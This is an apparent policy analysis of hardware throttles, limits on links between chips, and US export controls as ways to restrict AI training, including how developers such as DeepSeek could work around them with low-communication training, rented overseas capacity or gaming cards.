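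Ma and Forzani simulated only inference, but training also multiplies large tables. When they varied the number of rows from 128 to 4,096, the throttles that slow prompt reading became more effective than the others between 512 and 1,024 rows. Training normally uses thousands of rows, so a smaller cache would probably slow these multiplications considerably, while a slower response from the cache would have little effect.

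### What the throttles do to other programs

To test the effect on other users, Ma and Forzani ran six other programs in the simulator, from scientific computing, format conversion and graphics. The three cache throttles slowed these programs far less than the language-model routines. The throttle on each processor's own memory did too, except on FDTD3d, a physics program that also relies on that memory. Disabling whole processors slowed nearly everything.

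These results are encouraging, but they cover only six programs. Ma and Forzani took the programs from Nvidia's published code samples and ran them with their default settings. A small sample problem may fit into an eighth of the cache when a scientist's real problem would not.

The paper names only one of the six programs, FDTD3d, which updates a grid and does not multiply dense matrices. Nothing in the paper's description suggests that the other five multiply them either. A non-AI program that does would be the most important comparison for the sceptical argument, because the cache's effect depends on the size and shape of a matrix product, not its purpose. A chemist who multiplied two matrices of the same size as a language model's would presumably lose the same 80%. The throttles are selective mainly because few other programs multiply matrices like these.

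None of the six was a modern game. Some gaming cards, such as AMD's 2021 cards, depend heavily on a large cache, and cutting that cache to an eighth could hurt games badly. A throttle that is harmless on an accelerator might therefore be a poor choice for a gaming card.

Ma and Forzani also did not try slowing only the matrix units, the obvious alternative to their design. Disabling a whole processor also removes its vector unit, so it is not surprising that other programs performed worse. They argue that a more precise cut in the arithmetic would require an expensive redesign of the processor. That may be true of a throttle that switches on in the middle of a program, but it is hard to believe of a fixed cap, because Nvidia already sells gaming cards whose matrix units run at half speed when they keep totals in 32 bits.

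### Can software work around them?

Ma and Forzani claim that no software can get around their throttles. They say the routines they used already divide the work well, so a program rewritten for the throttled chip would gain very little. They did not rewrite a program to test this.

The claim looks doubtful for the smaller cache, because memory traffic depends heavily on the order in which the chip computes the tiles. Suppose the A100's 108 processors work on a compact block of tiles, about 10 high and 11 wide, and move along their rows and columns in step. At any moment they need pieces of only 10 sets of rows and 11 sets of columns, less than 0.2 MB in total, which fits in a 5 MB cache. Main memory would then deliver roughly 0.6 GB for the whole product instead of 6.4 GB, and could do so in less time than the arithmetic takes. Real processors drift out of step, so a program would not achieve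 all of this saving. But programmers already choose the order of tiles to reduce memory traffic, and an AI company would try to do the same.

Reduced cache bandwidth is harder to work around, because the data for every tile has to travel from the cache to a processor no matter what order the chip computes the tiles in. Larger tiles help a little. Tiles of 256 × 128 need a quarter less data for the same result, but much larger ones would not leave room for the running totals. Using 8-bit numbers helps more, because it halves the traffic. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model largely with 8-bit numbers, so this is a realistic option on chips that support them.

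Software is therefore likely to recover part of the lost speed, but probably much less than the sixteenfold gain on the CMP 170HX. Nvidia had slowed a single instruction on that card and left an obvious substitute at full speed. By contrast, every program has to move data through the memory system, and a developer can only reduce how much data it moves.

An owner might also attack the throttle itself. Ma and Forzani allow for an adversary who has the chip in hand but assume that nobody can alter its hardware. Kate's attack permanently changed settings that Nvidia had meant to be unchangeable, on the same type of chip that Ma and Forzani modelled.

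## Limiting how many chips can work together

A limit on the links between chips would not affect a gamer with a single card, but it would hamper a developer who needs tens of thousands of chips to work together. Such a limit would be very effective against ordinary training methods. However, researchers have found ways to train with far fewer data exchanges between chips. A company that already owned enough chips could probably get around the limit by using about one and a half to three times as much compute, but scientists who run the largest simulations could not get around it.

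### What the chips send each other

Groups of chips that train copies of the same model have to average their results, called gradients, after every step. Gradients consist of one number per parameter, so at two bytes per number, they take up 140 GB for a model with 70 billion parameters.

In the standard exchange, each group sends about twice this amount. The groups first pass pieces of their gradients round and add them up, and then pass the finished totals round. The time this takes depends on the links:

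- at 1 GB per second, 2 × 140 ÷ 1 = 280 seconds
- at 50 GB per second, 2 × 140 ÷ 50 = 5.6 seconds

The higher speed is that of a single GPU's network link in Meta's Llama 3 cluster. A real exchange of gradients there would be faster, because many GPUs each send part of them over their own links.

Suppose 4,096 H100s, in 16 groups of 256, train this model at half their peak speed and process 16 million tokens per step. The computation for each step takes 3.3 seconds. If the chips then had to wait 280 seconds for the exchange, the run would take more than 80 times as long.

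Chips also exchange activations, the intermediate results that one part of a model passes to the next. This happens when a developer splits a model across chips, which they can do in several ways:

- In tensor parallelism, several chips share each matrix product and combine their results in every layer, so they need very fast links.
- In pipeline parallelism, each chip holds a few consecutive layers and sends activations only to the chip that holds the next ones.
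- Expert parallelism is for models that contain many alternative sub-networks, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. Each chip holds some of the experts, and tokens travel to whichever chips they need.

This traffic can stay inside one group if the group has enough memory for the whole model. At eight bytes per parameter, a trillion-parameter model needs 8 TB during training, plus room for intermediate results. A group of 256 H100s has 20 TB of memory.

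Inference on a large model also needs fast links within each group of chips. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) calculates that a model like DeepSeek's could write at most 67 tokens per second for each user over links of 50 GB per second, and about 1,200 over links of 900 GB per second. But links between groups can be much slower, because different groups can serve different users without exchanging gradients, and text takes up very little data. According to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), DeepSeek reads prompts on groups of 32 chips, and each chip processes up to 9,213 tokens per second. At roughly four bytes per token, the group takes in about 1.2 MB per second, around a thousandth of 1 GB per second.

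### The fixed set

In October 2023 the US Commerce Department asked the public for technical ways to stop large numbers of accelerators from working together. Chip makers had an incentive to add such limits, since products with a good enough limit could become exempt from the new export rules published alongside the request (Federal Register, 2023).

In the department's example, a product would contain a set of up to perhaps 256 accelerators, with their ordinary processors and network cards. The chips could exchange data with each other at high speed, but the set could communicate with the outside at no more than 1 GB per second in at least one direction. Each device might prove its membership to the others with a cryptographic signature. The department hoped this would prevent the training of large models "with capabilities of concern" while allowing AI training at a small or medium scale.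 It asked for designs that would be hard to circumvent, and for comments on what they would cost, how long they would take to develop, and whether anyone would buy them.

Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND worked out a version of this idea in 2024 and called it a "fixed set". As Ansari describes it, chips would communicate at high speed only with pre-authorised chips in the same group, and slowly with all others. Scher and Thiergart give an example with 128 chips, and consider such limits one of the more promising ways to check that a data centre isn't doing a large training run. Links outside the group would carry enough data for a chatbot's tokens but not for the gradients exchanged in training.

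The size of the set also matters for inference. DeepSeek reads prompts on one group of 32 chips and writes answers on another group of 144. The second group needs the stored results of reading each prompt, which take up about 70 KB per token according to Zhao and colleagues, so the first group would have to send it at least 9 GB per second. Both groups would therefore need to be in the same set. Their 176 chips would fit in a set of 256, but DeepSeek would have to rearrange its service to use sets of 128.

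A set of 256 H100s running at half speed can do about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP in 100 days. This would be plenty for most university groups and start-ups, and is about a ninth of the European Union's threshold of 10^25. But newer chips are faster, so a government would have to lower the number of chips allowed from time to time, or limit their total speed instead.

Estimates of how soon anyone could build this differ, mainly because they rest on different assumptions. Ansari considers limits inside the chip speculative, but limits on the equipment around the chips achievable in the near term. Scher and Thiergart think minor changes to existing technology would probably be enough if inspectors can visit the data centre and monitor the hardware.

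### The H800 and DeepSeek-V3

Nvidia has already sold accelerators with slower links. In 2022, the United States restricted exports of chips that combined fast arithmetic with fast links, and Nvidia then made two such accelerators for China. The A800 was an A100 with its links cut from 600 to 400 GB per second, and the H800 was an H100 with its links cut from 900 to 400 GB per second. New rules ended sales of both in October 2023.

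DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. The model has 671 billion parameters, of which each token uses 37 billion. Zhao and colleagues, who work at DeepSeek, describe how the company adapted to the slower links:

- It avoided tensor parallelism during training. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) explains that engineers had to reduce memory use carefully to make this possible. They spread the layers over 16 pipeline stages and the experts over 64 chips in eight servers.
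- It gave every server eight network cards, one per GPU, to make up for the slower links inside the server.
- It changed the model itself. Each token goes to eight of 256 experts, which could be in eight different servers. DeepSeek limited each token to four servers, so that at most four copies of it have to cross the slower network between servers. The faster links inside each server then pass it on to the right chips.
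- It sent tokens to the experts as 8-bit numbers, which halved that part of the traffic.
- It arranged the work so that the chips could calculate and communicate at the same time.

Communication over the slower links still occupied up to 20 of each chip's processors, probably about 15% of them, which could otherwise have done arithmetic, though some of that work would have been necessary with faster links too. Zhao and colleagues calculate that the chips used 43.7% of their peak speed. This overstates the chips' efficiency because it is based on their 16-bit peak, while DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic at 8 bits, which is faster. They give no comparison with uncapped H100s, so the speed lost to the slower links is unknown.

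The limit on link speed can't have been crippling. DeepSeek processed about 273 billion tokens a day, and at that rate the training run's 14.8 trillion tokens would take 54 days. Zhao and colleagues say that the company's network design could have connected 16,384 GPUs, but "policy and regulatory constraints" kept it to just over 2,000. So the number of chips DeepSeek could get seems to have limited it more than the speed of their links did.

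This is only weak evidence against a fixed set, because the H800's cap was very mild. It applied to the links inside a server and left each GPU's network connection at 50 GB per second. For 256 GPUs, that adds up to 12,800 GB per second, compared with 1 GB per second in the Commerce Department's example.

### Training with few exchanges

The main weakness of a fixed set is that groups don't have to exchange gradients after every step. The best-known alternative is DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication training, which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2023. It works like this:

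1. All groups start with the same parameters. Each trains on its own data for many steps, such as 500, without contacting the others.
2. Each group subtracts its new parameters from the old ones to find how far it has moved.
3. The groups exchange and average these differences.
4. They apply the average to the old parameters, giving extra weight to changes that keep pointing in the same direction, and start again from the result.

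For the 70-billion-parameter model, an exchange at 1 GB per second still takes 280 seconds, but doing it once every 500 steps adds an average of 0.56 seconds per step. In the example with 16 groups, a step would take 3.9 seconds instead of 3.3, so the limit would make training about 17% slower rather than more than 80 times slower.

Even this delay is partly avoidable. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by a team at Google, describes a variant called Streaming DiLoCo that divides the model into fragments and exchanges them at different times. The chips keep training while a fragment is being sent, which has little effect on the model's quality if the delay is short.

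A more serious problem is that the groups' copies of the model diverge between exchanges, so the model learns less from the same amount of arithmetic. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) notes that DiLoCo can outperform ordinary training when there are few groups, but gets worse as the number of groups or the time between exchanges increases. Tests on a small language model in *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025) give an idea of the size of the effect. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of words the model is choosing between, so lower is better.

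| Exchange | Perplexity, two groups | Perplexity, four groups |
|---|---|---|
| After every step | 34.1 | 34.1 |
| Every 128 steps | 35.4 | 33.3 |
| Every 512 steps | 36.4 | 36.0 |

The loss is modest at 512 steps, and four groups exchanging every 128 steps showed a small gain. But an advanced training run would need far more than two or four groups. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) cites experiments in which going from one group to eight had the same effect as losing a third of the compute, so a developer would need 1.5 times as much compute for the same result. If every further eightfold increase has the same effect, 10,000 groups would need about six times as much compute as one group.

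By the same rule, a developer with 100,000 chips in about 390 groups of 256 would need 3.2 times as much compute. The compute used in the largest training runs grows four- or fivefold a year, so the limit would delay the developer by only nine or ten months. The rule extrapolates far beyond the numbers of groups in the experiments, so the true figure could be considerably higher or lower.

DeepSeek-V3 is a more realistic example. It was trained on 2,048 chips, which would form eight sets of 256. Exchanging 16-bit gradients for its 671 billion parameters once would take about 45 minutes at 1 GB per second. DeepSeek's training steps took 20 seconds, so ordinary training would be far too slow. With an exchange every 500 steps, communication would add an average of 5.4 seconds per step. With the 1.5-fold loss for eight groups included, the 54-day run would take about 100 days, or about 80 if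 streaming let all of the communication happen during computation. DeepSeek would also have had to rearrange the model, because it spread each copy over 1,024 chips. These figures assume that a model of this size would lose no more than the smaller ones in the experiments. Even so, it seems unlikely that a fixed set would have stopped DeepSeek.

Large developers have their own reasons to improve these methods. The Google team mainly wants to limit the delays caused by broken hardware. In ordinary training, one failed chip can hold up all the others. Decoupled DiLoCo divides the chips into groups that don't wait for each other, and a central program merges the updates that arrive in time. In a simulation with 2.4 million chips, ordinary training did useful work 40% of the time, even when it could continue without the failed chips. Using 16 independent groups raised this to 86%. The team reports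 that the resulting models perform about as well as normally trained ones, though its real experiments used only thousands of chips.

Companies also have a reason to split training across sites because they may not be able to find several gigawatts of electricity in one place. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a 10-gigawatt training run spread over a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, although it expects companies to build larger single sites first. A government that relied on a fixed set would therefore be counting on the failure of research that the leading AI companies want to succeed regardless of any restriction.

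### Training over the internet

Some companies already train models on computers scattered across the world, using connections much slower than a fixed set's. Epoch AI assumes a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second, less than a hundredth of 1 GB per second. It calculates that training DeepSeek-V3 at that speed would take about 5,000 years if the computers exchanged gradients after every step.

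The company Prime Intellect used fewer exchanges to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters. Training it on a trillion tokens took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. The participating groups worked alone for 100 steps, or about 38 minutes, and then spent 7 minutes exchanging results as 8-bit numbers, so communication took up only about 16% of the time. Epoch AI estimates that the finished model is about as capable as a conventional one trained with similar compute.

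These projects are still small. As of December 2025, the largest completed runs had used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP, about a thousandth of the compute used to train the biggest models, such as xAI's Grok 4. The largest active network that Epoch AI found was training a 72-billion-parameter model at about one three-hundredth of the speed of a leading data centre. Decentralised runs have been growing about twentyfold a year, compared with fivefold for the largest runs overall, and would catch up in five and a half years if both trends continued. Epoch AI doubts that they will, because volunteers would struggle to assemble enough chips, but it doesn't expect connection speeds to be the obstacle.

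This thousandfold gap is therefore better evidence for controlling who obtains accelerators than for limiting the links between them. Internet projects are small because they have few chips, while a company with 100,000 accelerators in fixed sets would already have the chips, along with connections over a hundred times as fast as a home's. But controlling who obtains accelerators gets harder if developers can combine chips from many places. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) points out that large, centralised data centres have been attractive to regulators because they are easy to detect and belong to a few companies. Scher and Thiergart worry that a government secretly breaking a treaty could spread a large training run over several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each.

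### Reinforcement learning

Developers now usually follow the main training run with reinforcement learning, especially for models that reason at length before they answer. The model makes many attempts at a problem, software scores them, and training adjusts the parameters to make attempts like the best ones more likely. Much of the work is therefore inference, which a fixed set allows by design. The chips that generate attempts need to receive the current parameters, but they send back only text and don't need to communicate with each other.

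The groups don't have to be exactly synchronized either. Epoch AI reports that the chips generating attempts often use parameters that are two to five training steps out of date, so they can keep working while new parameters arrive. Sending the 140 GB of parameters for a 70-billion-parameter model at 1 GB per second takes 140 seconds, which may be tolerable when a single step involves thousands of long answers.

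Prime Intellect has done this over the internet. For its INTELLECT-2 model, according to Epoch AI, it took an existing model with 32 billion parameters and combined the output of more than 800 groups of chips. Generating the attempts took four times as much compute as the training, partly because the software discarded sets of attempts that the model couldn't learn from.

A limit on links between chips would thus do little to slow reinforcement learning, and it would restrict a smaller share of total compute as developers use more of it for this kind of training. Developers still need a good model to start from, but anyone can download several capable models, so a company that could not do the main training run might start from one of those instead.

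### Supercomputers and the choice of a limit

A fixed set wouldn't affect games, but it could slow large scientific simulations more than AI. Suppose researchers simulate the flow of air on many sets of 256 chips. Each set handles a cube of air with 4,000 cells on each side, or 64 billion cells, and needs data from the cells just across its borders. If each chip is as fast as niconiconi's mining card was in the fluid simulation, the set can update all its cells in about 0.03 seconds. At 40 bytes per cell, the six faces of the cube come to 3.8 GB, which takes 3.8 seconds to send at 1 GB per second, so the simulation would run more than 100 times slower.

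An AI developer can skip 499 of every 500 exchanges because a model still learns when its copies become slightly different. But the air at the edge of one cube depends at every step on the air in the neighboring cube. The researchers could make fewer exchanges by sending a thicker layer of cells each time, but this would not reduce the total amount of data sent.

Many scientists would notice no difference, because their programs fit on a single set of chips. Others, such as weather forecasters, run the same simulation many times with slightly different starting conditions, and each set could handle its own runs. The limit would mainly harm scientists who run the largest single simulations. A government could spare them by selling unrestricted chips to trusted supercomputing centres, but it would then have to control who obtained those chips.

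A limit of 1 GB per second is probably too high to stop low-communication training. Text inference transfers so little data that a government could set the limit at 10 MB per second. An exchange for the 70-billion-parameter model would then take nearly eight hours. Even if exchanges happened only once every 500 steps, they would add an average of 56 seconds to each 3.3-second step, making training about 18 times slower. Compressing the exchanged numbers from 16 bits to 4 would reduce the slowdown to about five times. New parameters for reinforcement learning would take nearly four hours to arrive.

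So a tight limit could work quite well on accelerators that only serve finished chatbots. But honest users would have to wait nearly four hours to load a new model of this size over the same link, and they couldn't run almost any simulation that needed more than one set. AI developers would respond by exchanging results less often or compressing them further, and it is unclear how much they would lose by doing so at large scale. Ansari found no published analysis that identifies a bandwidth limit strict enough to prevent advanced training but loose enough for legitimate scientific computing. There may be no such limit, because simulations need frequent exchanges and training increasingly doesn't.

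## Controlling who obtains accelerators

No restriction on the chip itself has yet cleanly separated AI developers from other users, so governments have mostly tried to control who gets the chips. The United States has restricted China's access since October 2022. Its rules have probably kept Chinese developers short of computing power, although many have rented chips abroad and smugglers have brought others into China. The rules don't stop American companies from training whatever they like. They can therefore keep particular developers from training advanced models, but they were never meant to prevent such training everywhere.

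### Why governments can control computing power

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) compares computing power with the other inputs to AI development, which are data, algorithms and skilled people. It rates computing power high on four properties and rates no other input high on any of them.

- It is detectable, because a leading training run needs thousands of specialised chips in a large data centre that draws a lot of electricity.
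- It is excludable, because a seller can withhold a physical object. Anyone who has a copy of some data or an algorithm can pass it on.
- It is quantifiable, because an inspector can count chips and look up their speed. Nobody can measure a researcher's talent that way.
- Its supply chain is concentrated, because only a few companies can design or make the best chips.

The supply chain for advanced chips is highly concentrated. Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share of the market for designing data-centre GPUs at over 90%. In 2020, the Taiwanese company TSMC did about 90% of the contract manufacturing of the most advanced chips, and Samsung did the rest. TSMC depends on machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light to print the finest patterns on silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, which took decades and billions of dollars to develop.

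Nvidia's share of all AI chips has probably fallen since then, because Google and Amazon now design large numbers of their own. But manufacturing is no less concentrated. TSMC makes those chips too, and its share of contract manufacturing for chips of every kind rose to about 70% in 2025, according to the market research firm TrendForce. ASML is still the only supplier of EUV machines.

Controls on accelerators also affect few other products. O'Gara and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than one in 400,000 chips made in 2023 were high-end AI chips for data centres.

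Sastry and colleagues also explain why a government would want to act before training instead of regulating how people use the finished model. Running a model takes much less computing power than training it, so finding every computer that runs a copy is hard. Hackers can also steal a model that its developer wants to keep private.

However, the four properties don't all apply to the same thing. A data centre with 100,000 accelerators is easy to detect, but a single accelerator is small enough to smuggle in a suitcase. A seller can refuse to sell to a customer, but the customer can still rent computing power over the internet from someone who owns chips. Most of the leaks in the American controls come from these two gaps.

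### How US rules define a controlled chip

The American rules have to say which chips they cover, and they do so mainly with a score called total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-adds per second × bits per number

A multiply-add is two operations, so the score is the chip's speed in TFLOPS times its precision in bits. If a chip supports several precisions, the highest score counts. An H100 does 989 TFLOPS with 16-bit numbers, so its score is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. At 8 bits it is twice as fast, so the score is the same.

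The H20 in the table below is an accelerator that Nvidia made for China. The scores are calculated from Nvidia's specifications, and the other figures are taken directly from them.

| | H100 | H20 | RTX 4090 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed with 16-bit numbers, TFLOPS | 989 | 148 | 330 |
| TPP | 15,800 | 2,370 | 5,280 |
| Chip area, mm² | 814 | 814 | 609 |
| TPP per mm² | 19.4 | 2.9 | 8.7 |
| Memory bandwidth, GB/s | 3,352 | 4,000 | 1,008 |

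Total processing performance (TPP) measures how fast a chip can multiply and add. The main US export threshold is a TPP of 4,800, just below the A100's score of 4,992. The RTX 4090, a gaming card, also exceeds the threshold because the matrix units that run DLSS upscaling are very good at multiplying and adding, so an exporter needs the US government's permission to send one to China.

The score overstates this card's training performance. It uses the card's speed of 330 TFLOPS, which applies when running totals are kept at 16 bits. Training usually needs 32-bit totals, for which Nvidia halves the speed, and at that speed the score would be about 2,640. The formula misses this difference because it counts only the bits of the numbers being multiplied.

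A buyer could easily get round a threshold on speed alone by combining many smaller chips. In October 2023 the government added performance density, which is TPP divided by chip area, to the definition (Federal Register, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023). A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 is now controlled if its density is at least 5.92. Chips with lower densities face a lighter control, which starts at a TPP of 2,400, or at 1,600 if the density is at least 3.2.

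Many ordinary gaming cards would fail the density test, so the rules exempt chips that score below 4,800 and are not designed or marketed for data centres. Nvidia's L4 accelerator and its RTX 4070 Ti gaming card use the same chip design. The L4 scores about 1,940 with a density of 6.6, so it is controlled. The RTX 4070 Ti is faster, scoring about 2,570, but is exempt as a gaming card.

The rules distinguish gaming cards from AI accelerators by what Nvidia sells them for, which can't be determined by measuring the chip. This spares gamers from the restrictions, but it relies on buyers using the cards as intended, and some have already linked gaming cards together for AI.

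Nvidia designs products to stay within these limits. For China, it made the RTX 4090D with 114 working processors instead of 128, reducing its TPP to about 4,700. The RTX 5090D has a TPP of 4,750. The government restricted only who could buy which chips, but Nvidia responded by making a series of chips with fixed performance caps.

### The H20

Nvidia's H20 shows how a chip maker responds when the rules limit arithmetic and little else. The chip narrowly passes every test, with a TPP of 2,370, below the 2,400 at which the lighter control starts, and a density of 2.9, below the other limit of 3.2. Nvidia cut the arithmetic performance of an H100-class chip by 85% but gave it 19% more memory bandwidth than the H100, 96 GB of memory instead of 80, and the same 900 GB per second links.

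The H20's lower speed is a serious limitation for training. A 70-billion-parameter model that 1,024 H100s could train in 144 days would need about 6,800 H20s to train in the same time, if both chips reach the same fraction of their peak speed.

Generating answers for a few users depends mostly on memory bandwidth, so the H20 is about 19% faster at it than the H100. As the chip serves more users with each read of the parameters, arithmetic speed starts to matter. At 16-bit precision, each parameter takes two bytes and needs two operations per user, so the H20's arithmetic units are fully used at 37 users, and the H100 overtakes it at about 44. In long conversations, the H20 would stay ahead up to a larger number of users, because the chip also has to read stored results for each user.

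The H20 is a good design if the aim was to slow training but not inference. But reinforcement learning consists largely of inference, so the H20 is more useful for training than it seems. The chip is poor for some scientists because Nvidia cut its 64-bit throughput to about 1 TFLOPS, compared with 34 on the H100's vector units.

### From October 2022 to December 2026

In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which writes export rules for the US Commerce Department, first restricted chips that combined fast arithmetic with fast links to other chips. Nvidia responded with chips that had slower links, such as the H800, and a year later the bureau dropped the condition about links. A related measure in 2023 extended controls to more than 40 other countries to address smuggling, according to the Bangkok Post's *US plans AI chip curbs on Malaysia, Thailand over China concerns*. In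 December 2024, the bureau's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended controls to the fast memory that accelerators use.

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued the much broader AI Diffusion Rule. It divided countries into tiers and also restricted exports of the parameters of some advanced models. Allies and chip companies objected, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

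Policy on sales to China then changed direction several times. In April 2025 the government began to require a licence for the H20, which stopped sales, and it let them resume that summer. In January 2026 it went further and opened the way for the H200, which has the H100's arithmetic speed and so nearly seven times the H20's TPP. Until then, the government had presumed that it would refuse a licence for such a chip. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), it considers each application on its merits if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB per second. The exporter has to meet several conditions:

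- Sales must not delay any order from a customer in the United States.
- Shipments of the product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American customers have received.
- An independent American laboratory must test a sample from every shipment.
- The buyer must screen its own customers, and the application must list remote users from China and seven other places.

Oddly, the rule may allow a Chinese company to get H200s for a data centre in China, but by default the government still refuses the same company's application for a data centre in Malaysia.

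These sales have since stopped. Maggie Eastland reported in Business Standard in early December 2026 that Nvidia had told investors in November it was no longer selling H200s under licence, and that they should expect no revenue from China. Nvidia had still earned $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in the three months to October.

The rule that the government released on 16 November restricts renting. The older controls covered shipments to China and to Chinese companies elsewhere, but, as A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains, those companies could rent the same chips in data centres outside China. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), an exporter now needs a licence for the chips if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will give a company based in China, or in another restricted country, access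 to more than 12 million TPP. Data centres that already provide such access have 90 days to get a licence. Computing used only for commercial recommendations, such as those of online shops, can qualify for an exclusion.

Exporters now need a licence to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they report their shipments each month. The rule that imposes this requirement also formally abolishes the AI Diffusion Rule.

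Twelve million TPP is about 750 H100s, according to a TechCrunch calculation cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Running at half speed for 100 days, those chips could perform about 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP, about a third of the European Union's threshold for systemic risk. The limit counts data centres together if they share computing resources or work. However, a customer could rent 700 chips from each of several companies and train one model on all of them using existing low-communication methods, and none of the companies might know. Ansari raises the same problem with rules that make cloud providers check their customers' identity.

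### Which of these measures are law

Several bills before Congress would go further than the regulations, and three of them were close to passing on 4 December 2026. The AI Overwatch Act would block China and other countries of concern, for at least 18 months, from buying chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell generation, the one after the H200. According to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, the White House added the bill's provisions against remote access. The Match Act covers the machines that make chips. American officials would first negotiate with allies such as the Netherlands and Japan, and the administration would then impose controls on those countries' companies. The Chip Security Act would require location or inventory checks on exported chips.

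A fourth bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the Commerce Department authority over the renting itself, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper.

| Measure | Position on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| January 2026 rule on H200 licences | In force, but Nvidia has stopped these sales |
| November 2026 rule on remote access and five countries | Issued, with effect from 19 November; open for comment until 19 January |
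| AI Overwatch, Match and Chip Security Acts | Not law; House and Senate leaders and the Senate Banking Committee's chairman have approved adding them to the final defence bill |
| Remote Access Security Act | Not law, and not one of the three bills cleared |

The House passed its version of the defence bill on 22 July, as MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports, but negotiators had not yet published the final text, which both chambers must approve before it goes to the president. Eastland notes that Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the three measures will probably become law unless someone removes them first. In 2025, Nvidia and the White House got a similar measure removed.

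### What the controls have achieved, and what gets past them

The best evidence that the controls work is that Chinese developers have behaved as if they were short of chips. DeepSeek's engineers blamed regulatory constraints for the small size of their cluster. In November 2026 Chinese AI companies were trying to reserve capacity in overseas data centres before the new rule arrived, according to a Reuters report cited in The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). They would have had less reason to hurry if they had plenty of chips at home.

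Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the world's large AI clusters and China about 15%. These shares are only a rough guide to the effect of the controls. The data covered a small part of the world's clusters, Chinese owners have reason to hide theirs, and American companies would have spent more on chips than Chinese companies even without the controls.

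Renting chips overseas, which was legal until November, is the biggest measured leak in the controls. Singh, in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that rented overseas capacity could make up a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. Singh also reports a claim by Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Minimax and Ant Group all developed their latest models on Blackwell chips, which no one may export to China. DePue made the claim in a post on X, so it needs checking. Even if it is true, the companies could have rented the chips rather than smuggled them.

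Smuggling is harder to measure. The Center for a New American Security, another think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China the year before, with a middle estimate of 140,000. That range is too wide to show whether smuggling was a minor problem or supplied more chips than the largest American training runs of the time used. Prosecutors in Singapore have charged three men with fraud over the final destination of AI servers.

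The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company with data centres in Malaysia, led to the November rule. Megaspeed bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips in two years. If each accelerator and its share of a server cost $40,000, which is a guess, that is 120,000 accelerators. American officials suspect that some were smuggled to China, which Megaspeed denies. If Megaspeed instead rented all of them to Chinese customers from Malaysia, those customers could have used a cluster as big as a leading American developer's without anyone breaking the export rules of the time.

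China also makes its own accelerators. In June 2025 an American official told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 that year. Huawei's best model at the time was about three-quarters as fast as the H100 at arithmetic, so that output would equal at most about 150,000 H100s. Huawei has since planned to make many more. This source of chips matters most in the long run because American sellers don't control it.

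The controls seem to have made computing power scarcer and more expensive for Chinese developers without cutting them off. A fixed cap on arithmetic would have roughly the same effect, but access control doesn't require the chip to recognise anything and hardly affects gamers.

### Could gaming cards replace accelerators?

Controlling who obtains accelerators matters less if gaming cards can do the same work. The RTX 4090 performs 165 TFLOPS with the 32-bit accumulation that training needs, so six of them match the throughput of one H100.

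| | One H100 | Six RTX 4090s |
|---|---|---|
| Speed with 32-bit totals, TFLOPS | 989 | 991 |
| Memory | 80 GB | 144 GB, in pieces of 24 GB |
| Power | 700 W | 2,700 W |
| Fastest link to another chip | 900 GB/s | 64 GB/s |

The six cards would cost less than $10,000 at their original list price, well under half the usual price of an H100, though they would cost nearly four times as much to power.

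For the 70-billion-parameter model, a developer would need about 6,100 cards instead of 1,024 H100s. The model takes up 560 GB during training, so 32 cards could hold a copy with some room left for intermediate results. The links between the cards are too slow for tensor parallelism but fast enough for pipeline parallelism.

A long pipeline leaves cards idle while they wait for work. Suppose the run processes 16 million tokens per step, in texts of about 4,000 tokens. With 192 groups of 32 cards, each group gets about 20 texts. The last card can't start until the first text has passed through the other 31, so each card works for 20 out of every 51 turns, or 39% of the time. The groups also have to exchange their gradients, which would take about 6 seconds per step if every eight-card server had a 100-gigabit network connection. With both delays, the run would take about 14 months instead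 of 144 days. A good engineer could shorten the waits by dividing the work more finely.

So gaming cards could replace accelerators for training a model of this size, though the training would be slow and take a lot of effort. The export rules barely affect this option, since the exempt RTX 4090D is only about 11% slower than the RTX 4090.

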